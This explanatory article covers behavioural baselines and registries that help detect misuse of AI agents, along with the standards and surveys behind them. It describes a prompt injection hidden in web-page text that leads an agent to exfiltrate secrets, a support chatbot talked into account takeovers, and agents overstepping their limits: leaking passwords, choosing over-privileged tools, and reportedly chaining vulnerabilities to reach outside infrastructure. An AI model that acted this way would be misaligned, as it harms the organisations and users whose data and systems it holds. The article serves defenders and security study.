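# Behavioural baselines for AI agents: how declared owners, purposes and permissions help to detect misuse

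## What is a behavioural baseline, and why are AI agents hard to baseline?

A behavioural baseline is a model of the behaviour that an organisation expects from a user, a program or a device. Security software compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. Organisations have long kept baselines for their employees and are now starting to build them for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. It might answer customers' questions, reconcile invoices or review code, and it holds credentials for the organisation's systems to do this work. Anyone who takes control of the agent or copies its credentials gains the same access, and those systems treat the requests as legitimate. Access control does not detect such misuse, but a baseline may, because the pattern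 of actions can change even when the access rights do not.

Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries, to their customer records in Salesforce. Drift accessed the records using OAuth tokens, strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the exports for passwords and cloud access keys. The theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

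One victim was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) dates the first probing to 9 August and the first entry into the company's Salesforce records to 12 August. The intruder returned on 16 August to check the size of the dataset, and on 17 August copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, as Salesforce Ben recounts, before trying to delete the export job. Cloudflare learned of the abuse on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it. A baseline of the connection's normal use could have exposed signs of the campaign earlier, because the intruder counted the records in one table after another and some of the requests came from generic Python scripts and the anonymity network Tor. An alarm on 12 August would have given an analyst five days to act before the export, compared with about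 three minutes for an alarm during it.

A tool call is an action that an agent takes through an external function, such as reading a file or sending a payment. An agent's permission set is everything its credentials allow it to do through tool calls. A permission check compares a single request with that set and allows or blocks it, without considering the reason for the request or the agent's history. In an example from Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, an agent that is allowed to open a document repository suddenly retrieves far more from it than usual, and its permissions offer very little help in judging whether that matters.

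Judging an agent's behaviour requires knowing what the agent is for. An organisation can record an owner, the person or team answerable for the agent, and a declared purpose, which states what the agent or one of its tasks is meant to achieve. An out-of-purpose action is one that the permission set allows but the declared purpose does not need. Misuse is the use of an agent's access for ends its owner did not authorise. An out-of-purpose action can be a harmless mistake, such as opening an irrelevant file, while misuse may resemble the agent's normal work, as when a thief copies only records that the agent reads every day.

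### Three ways to detect an intrusion

Signature matching compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. After the Drift thefts, for instance, Larsen and colleagues published the network addresses and client names that the intruder had used, so that other companies could search their logs for them. Current products add lookup tables and counts over time to such rules. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes one alarm for five refused access requests within ten minutes and another for production access outside working hours by someone who is not on call. A signature takes little computing power to run and is easy to explain to the person who receives the alarm, but someone must have seen or imagined the attack beforehand.

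Anomaly detection starts from normal behaviour and flags departures from it, whether or not they match a known attack. Dorothy Denning, an American computer scientist, set out the general model in 1987, and many later systems built on it. Her design keeps a historical profile of each user, matches each new audit record to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. It does not depend on a particular platform, vulnerability or type of intrusion. Commercial products later adopted the approach as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), where "entity" covers devices and programs. According to *Blockchain and AI* (2026), these products look for patterns across logins, access, data transfers and interactions between systems, and can detect malicious activity that other tools classify as legitimate.

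Specification-based detection, developed in the 1990s, also needs no description of the attack, but it replaces the learned profile with a written one. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) dealt with programs that run with the full powers of the system administrator and had let in many intruders through subtle flaws. Signature matching could catch an attack on such a program only after someone had found the flaw. Ko's group instead wrote down what each program ought to do, based on its function and the system's security policy. They then built a monitor that compared audit trails, the time-ordered records of the program's actions, with the specification and reported any violation. The group says that its prototype caught several known attacks at once and that the specifications were concise. This is the developers' own account of a small test, but the specifications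 were plausibly concise because a program with a narrow function has little to specify.

Experts disagree about how far to trust learned baselines. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that slip out of human control, reports that the experts it consulted favoured anomaly detection as the most practical method. One called it the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. In other interviews for the study, however, people said that in cybersecurity at large, signatures written by humans have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags. This is testimony, not a measured comparison, but it is a reason to doubt that a baseline can replace hand-written rules.

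A baseline for an agent can draw on both a profile learned from its past behaviour and a written specification. The learned profile includes whatever the agent used to do, even things it should never have done, while the specification leaves out legitimate work that nobody foresaw.

### From people to agents

UEBA relies on employees behaving predictably. Most keep regular hours, use largely the same applications, connect from familiar places and do work that fits their role, as a security officer at the vendor Exabeam explains in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. An accountant who logs in at 3 a.m. from a new country and opens source code departs from several of these patterns at once.

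An agent may legitimately run around the clock, and a single workflow can touch dozens of services within seconds. Odd hours and rapid activity, which would give away an intruder in an employee's account, are therefore weak evidence of misuse in an agent's account, and alert thresholds that suit people would trigger constantly. Hunt still lists unusual operating times as a warning sign for agents. The two vendors' views are compatible if each agent is compared with its own schedule, since activity at noon can be odd for an agent that reconciles accounts every night. Location may remain more useful as evidence, judging by the Tor addresses in the Drift case.

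Identity is a harder problem because agents act on behalf of others. Many impersonate a user, so outside services receive what looks like a request from that user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it, and calls the result an auditable link from the first step. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys and the rest on credentials inherited from people. When several agents share a key, or an agent and an employee share an account, the log mixes their activity, so a baseline built from it does not describe any of them.

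Security teams already monitor service accounts, the accounts under which ordinary programs run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as worse than these accounts because they choose their actions at runtime, based on inputs their developers never saw, and can delegate to other agents. As a result, the same request can lead to different steps on different days.

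How different is a question that Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tried to answer by experiment. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 recorded runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs, in two ways:

- *Tool order.* The similarity of two runs is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If one run consists of search, read, send and the other of search, read, read, send, one edit separates them and the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.
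- *Arguments.* These are the details supplied with each call, such as a recipient or a date. The score is the number of details that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct details in both together. Two calls with the same recipient and subject but different dates share two details out of four and score 0.5.

The average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. Vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the scores to 0.79 and 0.52. Variation in arguments had no significant relation to whether the agent completed the task correctly, but low scores for tool order were associated with more failures. This suggests that tool order is the steadier measure for a baseline, and that much of the variation in arguments is harmless, such as a differently worded search query. A baseline should still include arguments, because a payment to the wrong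 account can differ from a proper one in a single argument.

Yagubyan also found that 60 per cent of first divergences occurred within the first two steps, and recommends a monitor that checks only those steps. This is poor advice for security, because the experiment contained no attacks and an instruction hidden in a document takes effect only after the agent opens it, which may be at step five. The tasks were also short, averaging about three tool calls even for the hard ones, and the models are older than those companies are now adopting. Agents' behaviour may vary more in longer work. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) note that agents can follow divergent strategies from identical starting states and that the variability compounds over time.

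An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly when it gets a new model, an edited system prompt (the standing instructions that define its role) or an additional tool, even though its name and credentials stay the same. A change in normal behaviour, whether gradual or sudden, is called drift. Employees' behaviour also drifts when they move to another department, but they do so far less often than developers edit prompts.

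Finally, an agent may not exist long enough to build up a behavioural history. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Some organisations will also issue a separate identity for each task. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes these task-level identities from identities that belong to the agent or its user. Task-level identities limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but each one accumulates almost no history. Defenders then have to tie a learned baseline to something that lasts longer, such as the configuration or declared purpose that the instances share.

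An agent built for one narrow job, however, can be more predictable than a person. Hunt describes one that reads a small number of internal documents and writes summaries for a particular team. Over time, it comes to work with familiar repositories, a known group of users and a predictable set of tools. Yagubyan's results partly support this, since five of the six models averaged about two distinct tool sequences or fewer in ten runs of a task. Such an agent resembles Ko's privileged programs more than Denning's users, and a short specification may cover most of what it should do. But Yagubyan did not observe people doing the same tasks, so the comparison with a person is an inference. The argument is also weaker for agents with broader jobs. A general assistant that takes any request from any employee has no single routine to learn, and measured consistency fell when requests were vague.

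### Four causes of misuse

What a baseline can detect depends on how the misuse came about. An outsider may hijack the agent or steal its credentials, an insider may give it improper instructions, or the agent may overstep its task without anyone telling it to.

A hijacked agent does the attacker's work itself, usually because of prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that the agent reads. Researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg hid instructions on a web page in white text on a white background. An agent that read the page during a routine search could then fetch a secret from the company's internal files and send it to the attacker's server through its own web search tool, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* (2025). The team made 1,068 attempts on each model. Some models resisted nearly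 all of them, but others were far more susceptible. During such an attack, the agent runs its usual program with its usual credentials, and only its sequence of actions is abnormal.

The hackers in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* say they took over prominent Instagram accounts just by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on file. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) reports that the attack lasted roughly six weeks and that about 20,000 accounts were stolen. This is a less clear example than Drift, because a stricter check on who was asking could have stopped the attack. SC Media recommends that a tool verify that the user requested an action, as well as that the agent has the right to perform it. A baseline would have struggled to flag any single request, since changing an email address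 is ordinary work for a support agent.

An intruder who steals an agent's credentials can use them without involving the agent. The Drift intruder did not need to deceive the chat agent, because outside scripts could present its tokens directly to Salesforce. The agent's own record of its tool calls would contain nothing about the theft. The service that received the requests has the evidence, so the useful baseline is for the credential, covering which software normally presents it, from where, and for how much data.

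An insider's improper instructions reach the agent through the same channel as legitimate ones. In one of two incidents that the security vendor NordLayer supplied for TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an employee wanted an AI assistant to read internal documentation that the company's official connection appeared to block. The employee asked whether a newly created access token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The motive may have been convenience. The logs of such a case would contain no foreign address or hidden instruction, so a detector has to compare the instruction, or its result, with what the employee and the agent were authorised to do.

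In NordLayer's other incident, which had no wrongdoer, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to some software. The project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file. The assistant read the whole file, which also held production passwords, and sent the contents to an external AI service in each of ten sessions over three weeks. When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which included more passwords. Reading the whole file would have looked normal against a baseline learned during those three weeks, but comparing it with the declared purpose, reviewing code, would have shown from the first session that the assistant didn't need the production passwords. An agent can also go well beyond its permissions. Hunt cites an OpenAI model that, while pursuing its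 given objective during a test, reportedly chained vulnerabilities together and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The causes are harder to tell apart in a log than in theory. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ warns that an outsider working through an agent may look much like an internal agent pushing against its limits. He advises investigators to examine what happened before and after the attempted access. The right remedy depends on the cause. Revoking a token shuts out a thief but leaves a poisoned web page in place for the next agent that reads it. Neither revoking the token nor removing the page stops an employee who keeps giving the same instruction.

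## What is recorded about an agent's owner, purpose and permissions?

An agent registry is an organisation's list of its AI agents, with the identity, owner, purpose and permissions of each. It supplies the written part of a behavioural baseline. Practitioners have not agreed on what an entry must contain. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public which details are essential. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*), lists only the agent's owner, its access and its model. With those details, an analyst knows whom to call about an agent but cannot tell whether a particular action is part of its job. A fuller entry adds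 the declared purpose, the approved tools, the people who may instruct the agent and an expiry date.

### The entry for an invoice-matching agent

Suppose that a company's accounts department uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices before anyone pays them. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order and the delivery note, compares quantities and prices, and either records a match or passes the invoice to a clerk. Such access is fairly common. In a survey of 501 US professionals for the email security vendor IRONSCALES, 30 per cent said that their organisations let agents into finance, billing or payment systems. A full entry for the invoice-matching agent might look like this:

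| Field | Entry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice matcher, production copy, accounts department | Workload identity (SPIFFE) |
| Keys | The agent's own certificate, renewed every hour | Workload identity (SPIFFE) |
| Owner | Accounts payable manager | Staff directory, kept current through SCIM |
| Declared purpose | Match each supplier invoice to its purchase order and delivery note; record a match or send the invoice to a clerk | The owner's own words |
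| Permission set | Read invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes; read suppliers' names, addresses and bank details; write match results; add items to the clerks' queue | OAuth scopes and the accounting system's access lists |
| Approved tools | Invoice search, order lookup, delivery lookup, supplier lookup, match recorder, clerks' queue, each at a fixed version | Allow list |
| Model and version | The exact model release and version 14 of the system prompt | Deployment settings |
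| Who may instruct it | Accounts payable clerks and the nightly scheduler | Staff groups, kept current through SCIM |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews the entry | The registration form |

The agent needs suppliers' names and addresses because the name on an invoice does not always match the one on the order. During the pilot, it also needed their bank details to compare the account number on each invoice with the supplier's file. The company later moved that check to the payment system but did not withdraw the agent's permission to read bank details. Reading them is now an out-of-purpose action, but the accounting system would still return them through the supplier lookup, a tool the agent uses every day. A thief with the agent's credentials could therefore collect every supplier's account number.

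### Identity, keys and owner

The identity field has to tie the entry to a running program. The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is with an API key, a fixed string that the program sends with each request. But NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can make the same requests. Keys also tend to give broad access, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

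A workload identity is based on a check of the program itself. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for such identities. When a program requests one, an issuing service checks facts such as which machine the program runs on and which software image it started from. If these match a registered workload, the service issues a short-lived certificate or signed token containing the workload's name. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE as one way to identify and authenticate agents. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen certificate can be used, but they don't stop a hijacked agent from using its own.

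Spruce Systems (2026), a company that answered NIST's questions, would attach the identity to the environment where the agent runs, along with its storage, computing power and network access. This works for a baseline as long as each environment holds a single agent, because the actions of agents that share an environment would be recorded under the same identity.

The owner's name can come from the staff directory. SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. When a clerk resigns, the directory can send a SCIM message that disables the clerk's accounts in those systems. Booth and colleagues see SCIM as a potential way to manage agents' identities. A registry could use the same message to suspend an agent whose owner has left, or to ask for a new owner. But SCIM's core format describes users and groups,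 so a company has to add its own field to link an agent to its owner.

The owner should be someone who understands the work. Patricia Titus, field security chief at the vendor Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that owners should establish what is normal for their agents and help to set the guardrails. An accounts payable manager would see that an agent that matches invoices does not need bank details, but an engineer who only maintains the connection might not. In the IRONSCALES survey, IT departments were mainly responsible for approving agents at 78 per cent of organisations, which suggests that many agents get their permissions from people who know the systems better than the work the agents do.

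### Permissions, tools and instructions

An agent's permissions often take the form of OAuth tokens, like those the Drift intruder stole. A typical token lists the service it is for, its expiry time and its scopes, which are named bundles of permissions such as "read invoices". NIST recommends an extension called DPoP, which ties the token to a private key so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

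The OpenID Foundation's paper recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, and a procedure called token exchange can produce them. Suppose that a clerk called Maria asks the agent to recheck an invoice. The agent sends the authorisation server Maria's token and proof of its own identity. The server returns a new token with Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor. The accounting system can then log that the agent acted for Maria, and can refuse anything that Maria is not allowed to do. In the nightly run, the agent is not acting for a user, so it uses its own identity. The agent's entry has to cover both arrangements.

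Scopes are often broad. A scope called "read suppliers" may cover both addresses and bank accounts, so an agent that needs only addresses can also have access to bank accounts without anyone noticing. NIST mentions two specifications that can help to narrow permissions. Rich Authorization Requests let an agent ask for, say, only one supplier's name and address. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the details of an authorisation along a delegation chain (the sequence of grants from a person to an agent and on to further agents) and help to narrow the authority at each step.

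The list of approved tools needs separate upkeep because a tool can change while the permissions stay the same. If a new version of the supplier lookup returned bank details by default, the invoice matcher would start reading them without any change in its own behaviour. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a vendor's survey, found that 14 per cent of organisations let agents connect this way without restriction. Among those that kept an approved list, 49 per cent had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it.

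The model field lets an analyst check whether a new model explains a sudden change in behaviour. Public disclosures of incidents rarely include this detail. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the vendor Manifold Security examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, though the companies may well have recorded this internally without disclosing it.

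A list of people who may instruct the agent helps against misuse by insiders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies, describes an agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the employee does not belong to the privileged IT group. A check against the list would have stopped the request. It would not stop prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice, because an authorised clerk started the task and the model processes the clerk's request and the invoice as text in the same context.

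An expiry date forces someone to decide whether the agent still needs its access. Permissions can expire much sooner than the entry. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes just-in-time provisioning, which grants access for a specific task and revokes it automatically when the task ends. If the invoice matcher had to request its permissions every night, it would have lost access to the bank details as soon as its developers removed them from the request.

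### Why purpose fits the standards poorly

Together, these standards can establish which program sent a request, for whom it acted and what it was allowed to do, but none of them requires a reason for the request. Even a Rich Authorization Request for one supplier's bank details specifies the data but not why the agent needs it.

Under A2A, a protocol that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks, each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its capabilities and the authentication it requires. The listed capabilities may differ from the purpose the agent was deployed for. For example, an invoice product's card might list extracting bank details, although the accounts department deployed it only to match invoices.

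A company could add a purpose label to its own tokens, or use an access system that uses such labels. Booth and colleagues list one candidate, Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, data, their attributes and the access policies as a single graph. An administrator could attach the attribute "invoice matching" to the agent and to the records it needs. Someone would still have to decide which records those are, and translating a written statement of purpose into access rules is a separate problem.

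Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A way to do this would help with honest mistakes, but a hijacked agent could just as easily give a false reason. The declared purpose is useful to a detector because it comes from the owner and the agent cannot rewrite it. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that an agent's tool calls may each be authorised while their combined effect exceeds the task. They argue that existing systems for managing identity and access were not built to detect this. For example, the invoice matcher might have good reason to look up one supplier's address, but not every supplier's in a single night.

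### What official bodies ask for

The joint guidance published in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom makes the strongest recommendations on registries. It advises developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. It also advises organisations to keep a trusted registry that ties these identities to authorised roles, periodically reconcile it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed in it.

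Comparing the registry with the agents that are running can reveal two kinds of error. An agent may be running without an entry, in which case someone has to find out who started it. The registry may also list an agent that isn't running, in which case its credentials should be revoked. If unlisted agents are refused, the registry controls which agents can operate, and staff have a strong reason to register an agent before they use it. But a missing or outdated entry will then interrupt legitimate work, which may tempt people to borrow a listed agent's credentials.

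The recommended registry ties identities to roles, which are broader than purposes. The invoice matcher would count as a "reader", one of the guidance's example roles, whether it read delivery notes or bank details. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise operators to compare an agent's active objectives with approved specifications before it acts, and to write explicit "do-not-do" rules. They do not include these in the registry, but a company could store the approved objective in the agent's entry. The guidance supports its advice with invented scenarios and does not measure how much a registry improves detection.

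NIST has been slower to take a position. In its concept paper of February 2026, it asks about essential metadata and intent. It also asks whether identity details should be fixed or depend on the task, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing for a talk by one of the paper's writers.

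In a later post that draws on those responses, NIST says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It also warns that agents running on employees' computers under the employees' own accounts are hard to include in a central list. The post does not settle which details an entry needs or how to express a purpose. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, announces a summary of the comments on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI) and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. In November 2026 the page did not yet list the practice guide that the concept paper had promised as the final product.

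NIST and two other US agencies published a separate document on AI incidents in October 2026. The Mitiga co-founder objects that its monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omits OAuth grants and API tokens. The objection is a fair warning to companies that might use the document as a checklist. But the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so the omission does not mean it advises against recording grants and tokens.

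### How common are these records?

Most figures on current practice come from companies that sell agent security, and they reflect what respondents believe about their own organisations. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees for a report published in November 2026. According to the company's announcement, 46 per cent said they were not at all effective at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew reports that 43.6 per cent had a difficult time defining it. These claims differ, since people can find a task difficult and still manage it. The company's wording is safer to rely on.

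About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. Only about one in seven fell between the extremes, a strange distribution for such a new skill. Some respondents may have had a simple activity threshold in mind and others a full profile. The coverage figures are probably more reliable, because they concern only whether a baseline exists. Baselines for user sign-ins were kept by 76.2 per cent of respondents, and baselines for AI agents by roughly half. Yet about 72 per cent said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as agents and service accounts, than from people. This is hard to explain, because fewer had baselines for those identities.

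A baseline can exist without a registry, but Titus attributes much of the difficulty to missing inventories and weak governance. Other surveys suggest that complete inventories are rare. In a survey by the vendor Rubrik, only 23 per cent of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders reported full visibility of their agents. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* notes that Rubrik thought even this figure too high. In Cequence's survey, 94 per cent of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent of the same respondents actually provisioned agents that way.

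There is less independent evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, found in *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) that most organisations still manage AI identities with older tools and manual processes. The Alliance also runs surveys for vendors. The agent security company Zenity commissioned one of these, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 per cent of organisations. NIST, which has no product to sell, describes sharing credentials with agents as common but gives no percentages. The weaknesses are therefore well documented, but their exact extent is uncertain.

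### How entries go wrong

An agent becomes an orphan when its owner leaves or its project ends but its credentials still work. In Cequence's survey, companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31 per cent of their agent pilots, and many of these had real access that nobody removed. When an orphan triggers an alarm, there is nobody to alert. If its entry correctly marked it as retired, misuse would be easy to spot, because any request from it would be suspicious. Many companies do not check often enough to keep such entries correct. Only 34 per cent of organisations regularly rotate or audit service accounts and other non-human identities, according to *The State of Identity Security* (2026) by the security vendor Sophos.

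Shared credentials can hide a permission that an agent doesn't need. If the invoice matcher used the same key as an agent that prepares payments, reading bank details would look normal for that key. Agents' activity is also often confused with people's. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey for the vendor Aembit in which 68 per cent of organisations could not accurately distinguish the two. Just over half said that agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for humans or other systems.

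A purpose can also be too vague to test. "Support the accounts department" would cover matching an invoice, reading bank details and changing them. The owner can check the wording by trying to name an action that the permission set allows but the purpose rules out. Reading bank details is an obvious example under the fuller purpose in the table. If there is no such action, as may happen with the vague purpose, the field cannot help a detector. If the purpose is too narrow, legitimate work will look out of purpose, for example when the agent also has to handle credit notes but the owner forgot to mention them.

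Unneeded permissions stay in place because removing one might break something, while keeping it causes no visible problem. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to the Aembit survey said that agents often receive more access than they need. The joint guidance describes a scenario similar to the invoice matcher, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

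One remedy is to list the permissions that an agent has not used for several months. The list would include the invoice matcher's access to bank details, but it might also include a permission that an agent needs only at the end of the financial year, so the owner has to decide which to remove. Copying permissions into the registry automatically does not solve this problem. The invoice matcher's entry would correctly include access to bank details, and a reviewer could mistake that for approval unless they compared it with the declared purpose.

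## How do these records define expected behaviour?

An agent's registry entry and audit trail give a detector three sets of actions to compare: those the agent's permissions allow (G), those its declared purpose requires (N), and those in its recorded history (H). The right response to a new action depends on which of these sets contain it.

Someone first has to decide what counts as one action. The invoice-matching agent reads suppliers' addresses and bank details through the same supplier lookup, so both kinds of read look the same in a history that stores only tool names. If the history also stored every invoice number, nearly every call would count as a new action. Below, an action means a tool together with the kind of data it reads or changes.

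### What a purpose needs

Software can copy an agent's permissions from access lists and its past actions from logs, but deciding which actions serve its purpose takes judgement. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) studies the same problem in hospitals, where staff may open medical records only for purposes such as treatment. It proposes that an action serves a purpose when it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose and the plan would fail without it.

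This test is weaker than strict necessity. If a doctor has to consult one of two specialists, sending the record to either one is for the diagnosis, even though neither transfer is necessary in itself. If the X-ray already shows what is wrong, the transfer is redundant. Similarly, the invoice matcher might confirm a supplier's name from the purchase order or through the supplier lookup, and either would be for matching. Reading the supplier's bank details is redundant because it would not change the result of the match.

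The order of actions matters too. In the hospital example, the specialist's practice works only with X-rays, so a doctor who sends the record before taking an X-ray cannot be sending it for treatment. Similar reasoning applies to an agent that records a match before it has read the delivery note. But the same action can serve several purposes, and an auditor sees only the behaviour. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes rule out every permitted purpose but can never be sure of the actual one. An action in N is therefore consistent with the purpose but may still be misuse.

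Expected behaviour also depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), which deals with add-on instructions and code for agents, points out that the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another. For its nightly run, the invoice matcher needs the purchase orders for all new invoices, but it needs only one purchase order when a clerk asks it to recheck a single invoice.

### Where an action can fall

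| Where the action falls | Invoice-matching example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outside G | Tries to change a supplier's bank details, and the accounting system refuses | An attack, an agent overstepping its task, or a missing permission |
| In G but outside N | Reads bank details | Misuse, a mistake or an outdated purpose |
| In G and N but not in H | Reads a credit note for the first time, after the owner adds credit notes to the purpose | Legitimate new work |
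| In G, N and H | Reads purchase orders | Normal work, unless the volume, order, target or requester is wrong |

Refusing an action outside G prevents the harm, but the attempt is still evidence of possible misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends checking access before a tool runs, partly to expose attempts to gain more privileges. If the invoice matcher repeatedly tries to change bank details, someone should investigate even though every attempt fails. The explanation may be innocent, such as a new duty for which nobody granted permission.

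Access control allows actions that are in G but outside N, and there are usually many of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions. That figure compares G with H, so some of the unused permissions may be needed for work that comes up once a year. The paper also cites a finding that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site, had excessive privileges.

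Even the smallest permission that lets an agent finish a task can allow more than the task needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for these smallest permissions and found that some tasks have no single smallest one. For example, an agent can read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One authorises 286 operations across 10 services and includes the power to change data. The other is read-only but authorises 565 operations across 27 services. Neither contains the other, so which is smaller depends on which risk matters more. With either permission, the agent can do hundreds of things that the task does not need, and only the declared purpose distinguishes them from its job. About 30 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, had no single smallest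 choice, compared with 3.2 per cent of tasks based on Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' permission tables, so the rates for real agents may differ.

Agents can take these actions even when no attacker is involved. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites tests in which eleven models commonly chose more powerful tools than they needed, and did so more often after a failure. Computer Weekly's *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* describes an account reconciliation agent that finds a puzzling error, decides that data on wealthy customers might explain it, and then makes only valid queries.

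If an action is in all three sets, a detector has to check more than the action itself. The simplest thing to check is volume. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals and compares each proposed call with a cumulative limit. The order of calls can also reveal misuse that no single call shows. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a database read, harmless in itself, followed by an email to an outside address. *VIGIL* (2026) offers a language for writing rules about order, such as a requirement that a particular check come before an action.

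A useful rule for targets is that each should come from the instruction or from an earlier tool's output. It comes from the experiment in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which builds its test tasks so that every detail in a tool call has one of these sources. By that rule, an invoice matcher rechecking one invoice has no reason to look up a supplier that neither the invoice nor its order mentions. The requester can be compared with the registry's list of people who may instruct the agent.

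### How surprising is a read of bank details?

Suppose that the invoice matcher's last 10,000 logged calls include 6,000 reads of purchase orders and three reads of bank details, left over from the end of the pilot. A history-based detector can score each action by its surprise, or surprisal, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines as the negative logarithm of an event's probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

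- Reading a purchase order: −log₂(6,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.7 bits
- Reading bank details: −log₂(3 / 10,000) ≈ 11.7 bits

Each additional bit halves the probability, so a read of bank details is nearly as unlikely as tossing twelve heads in a row. An action that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. A common correction adds one to the count for every kind of action. If there are eight kinds, including credit notes, the agent's first read of a credit note scores −log₂(1 / 10,008), or about 13.3 bits. With the same correction, reading bank details scores 11.3 bits, so a score based on history alone ranks the legitimate credit note read as more suspicious than the out-of-purpose read of bank details.

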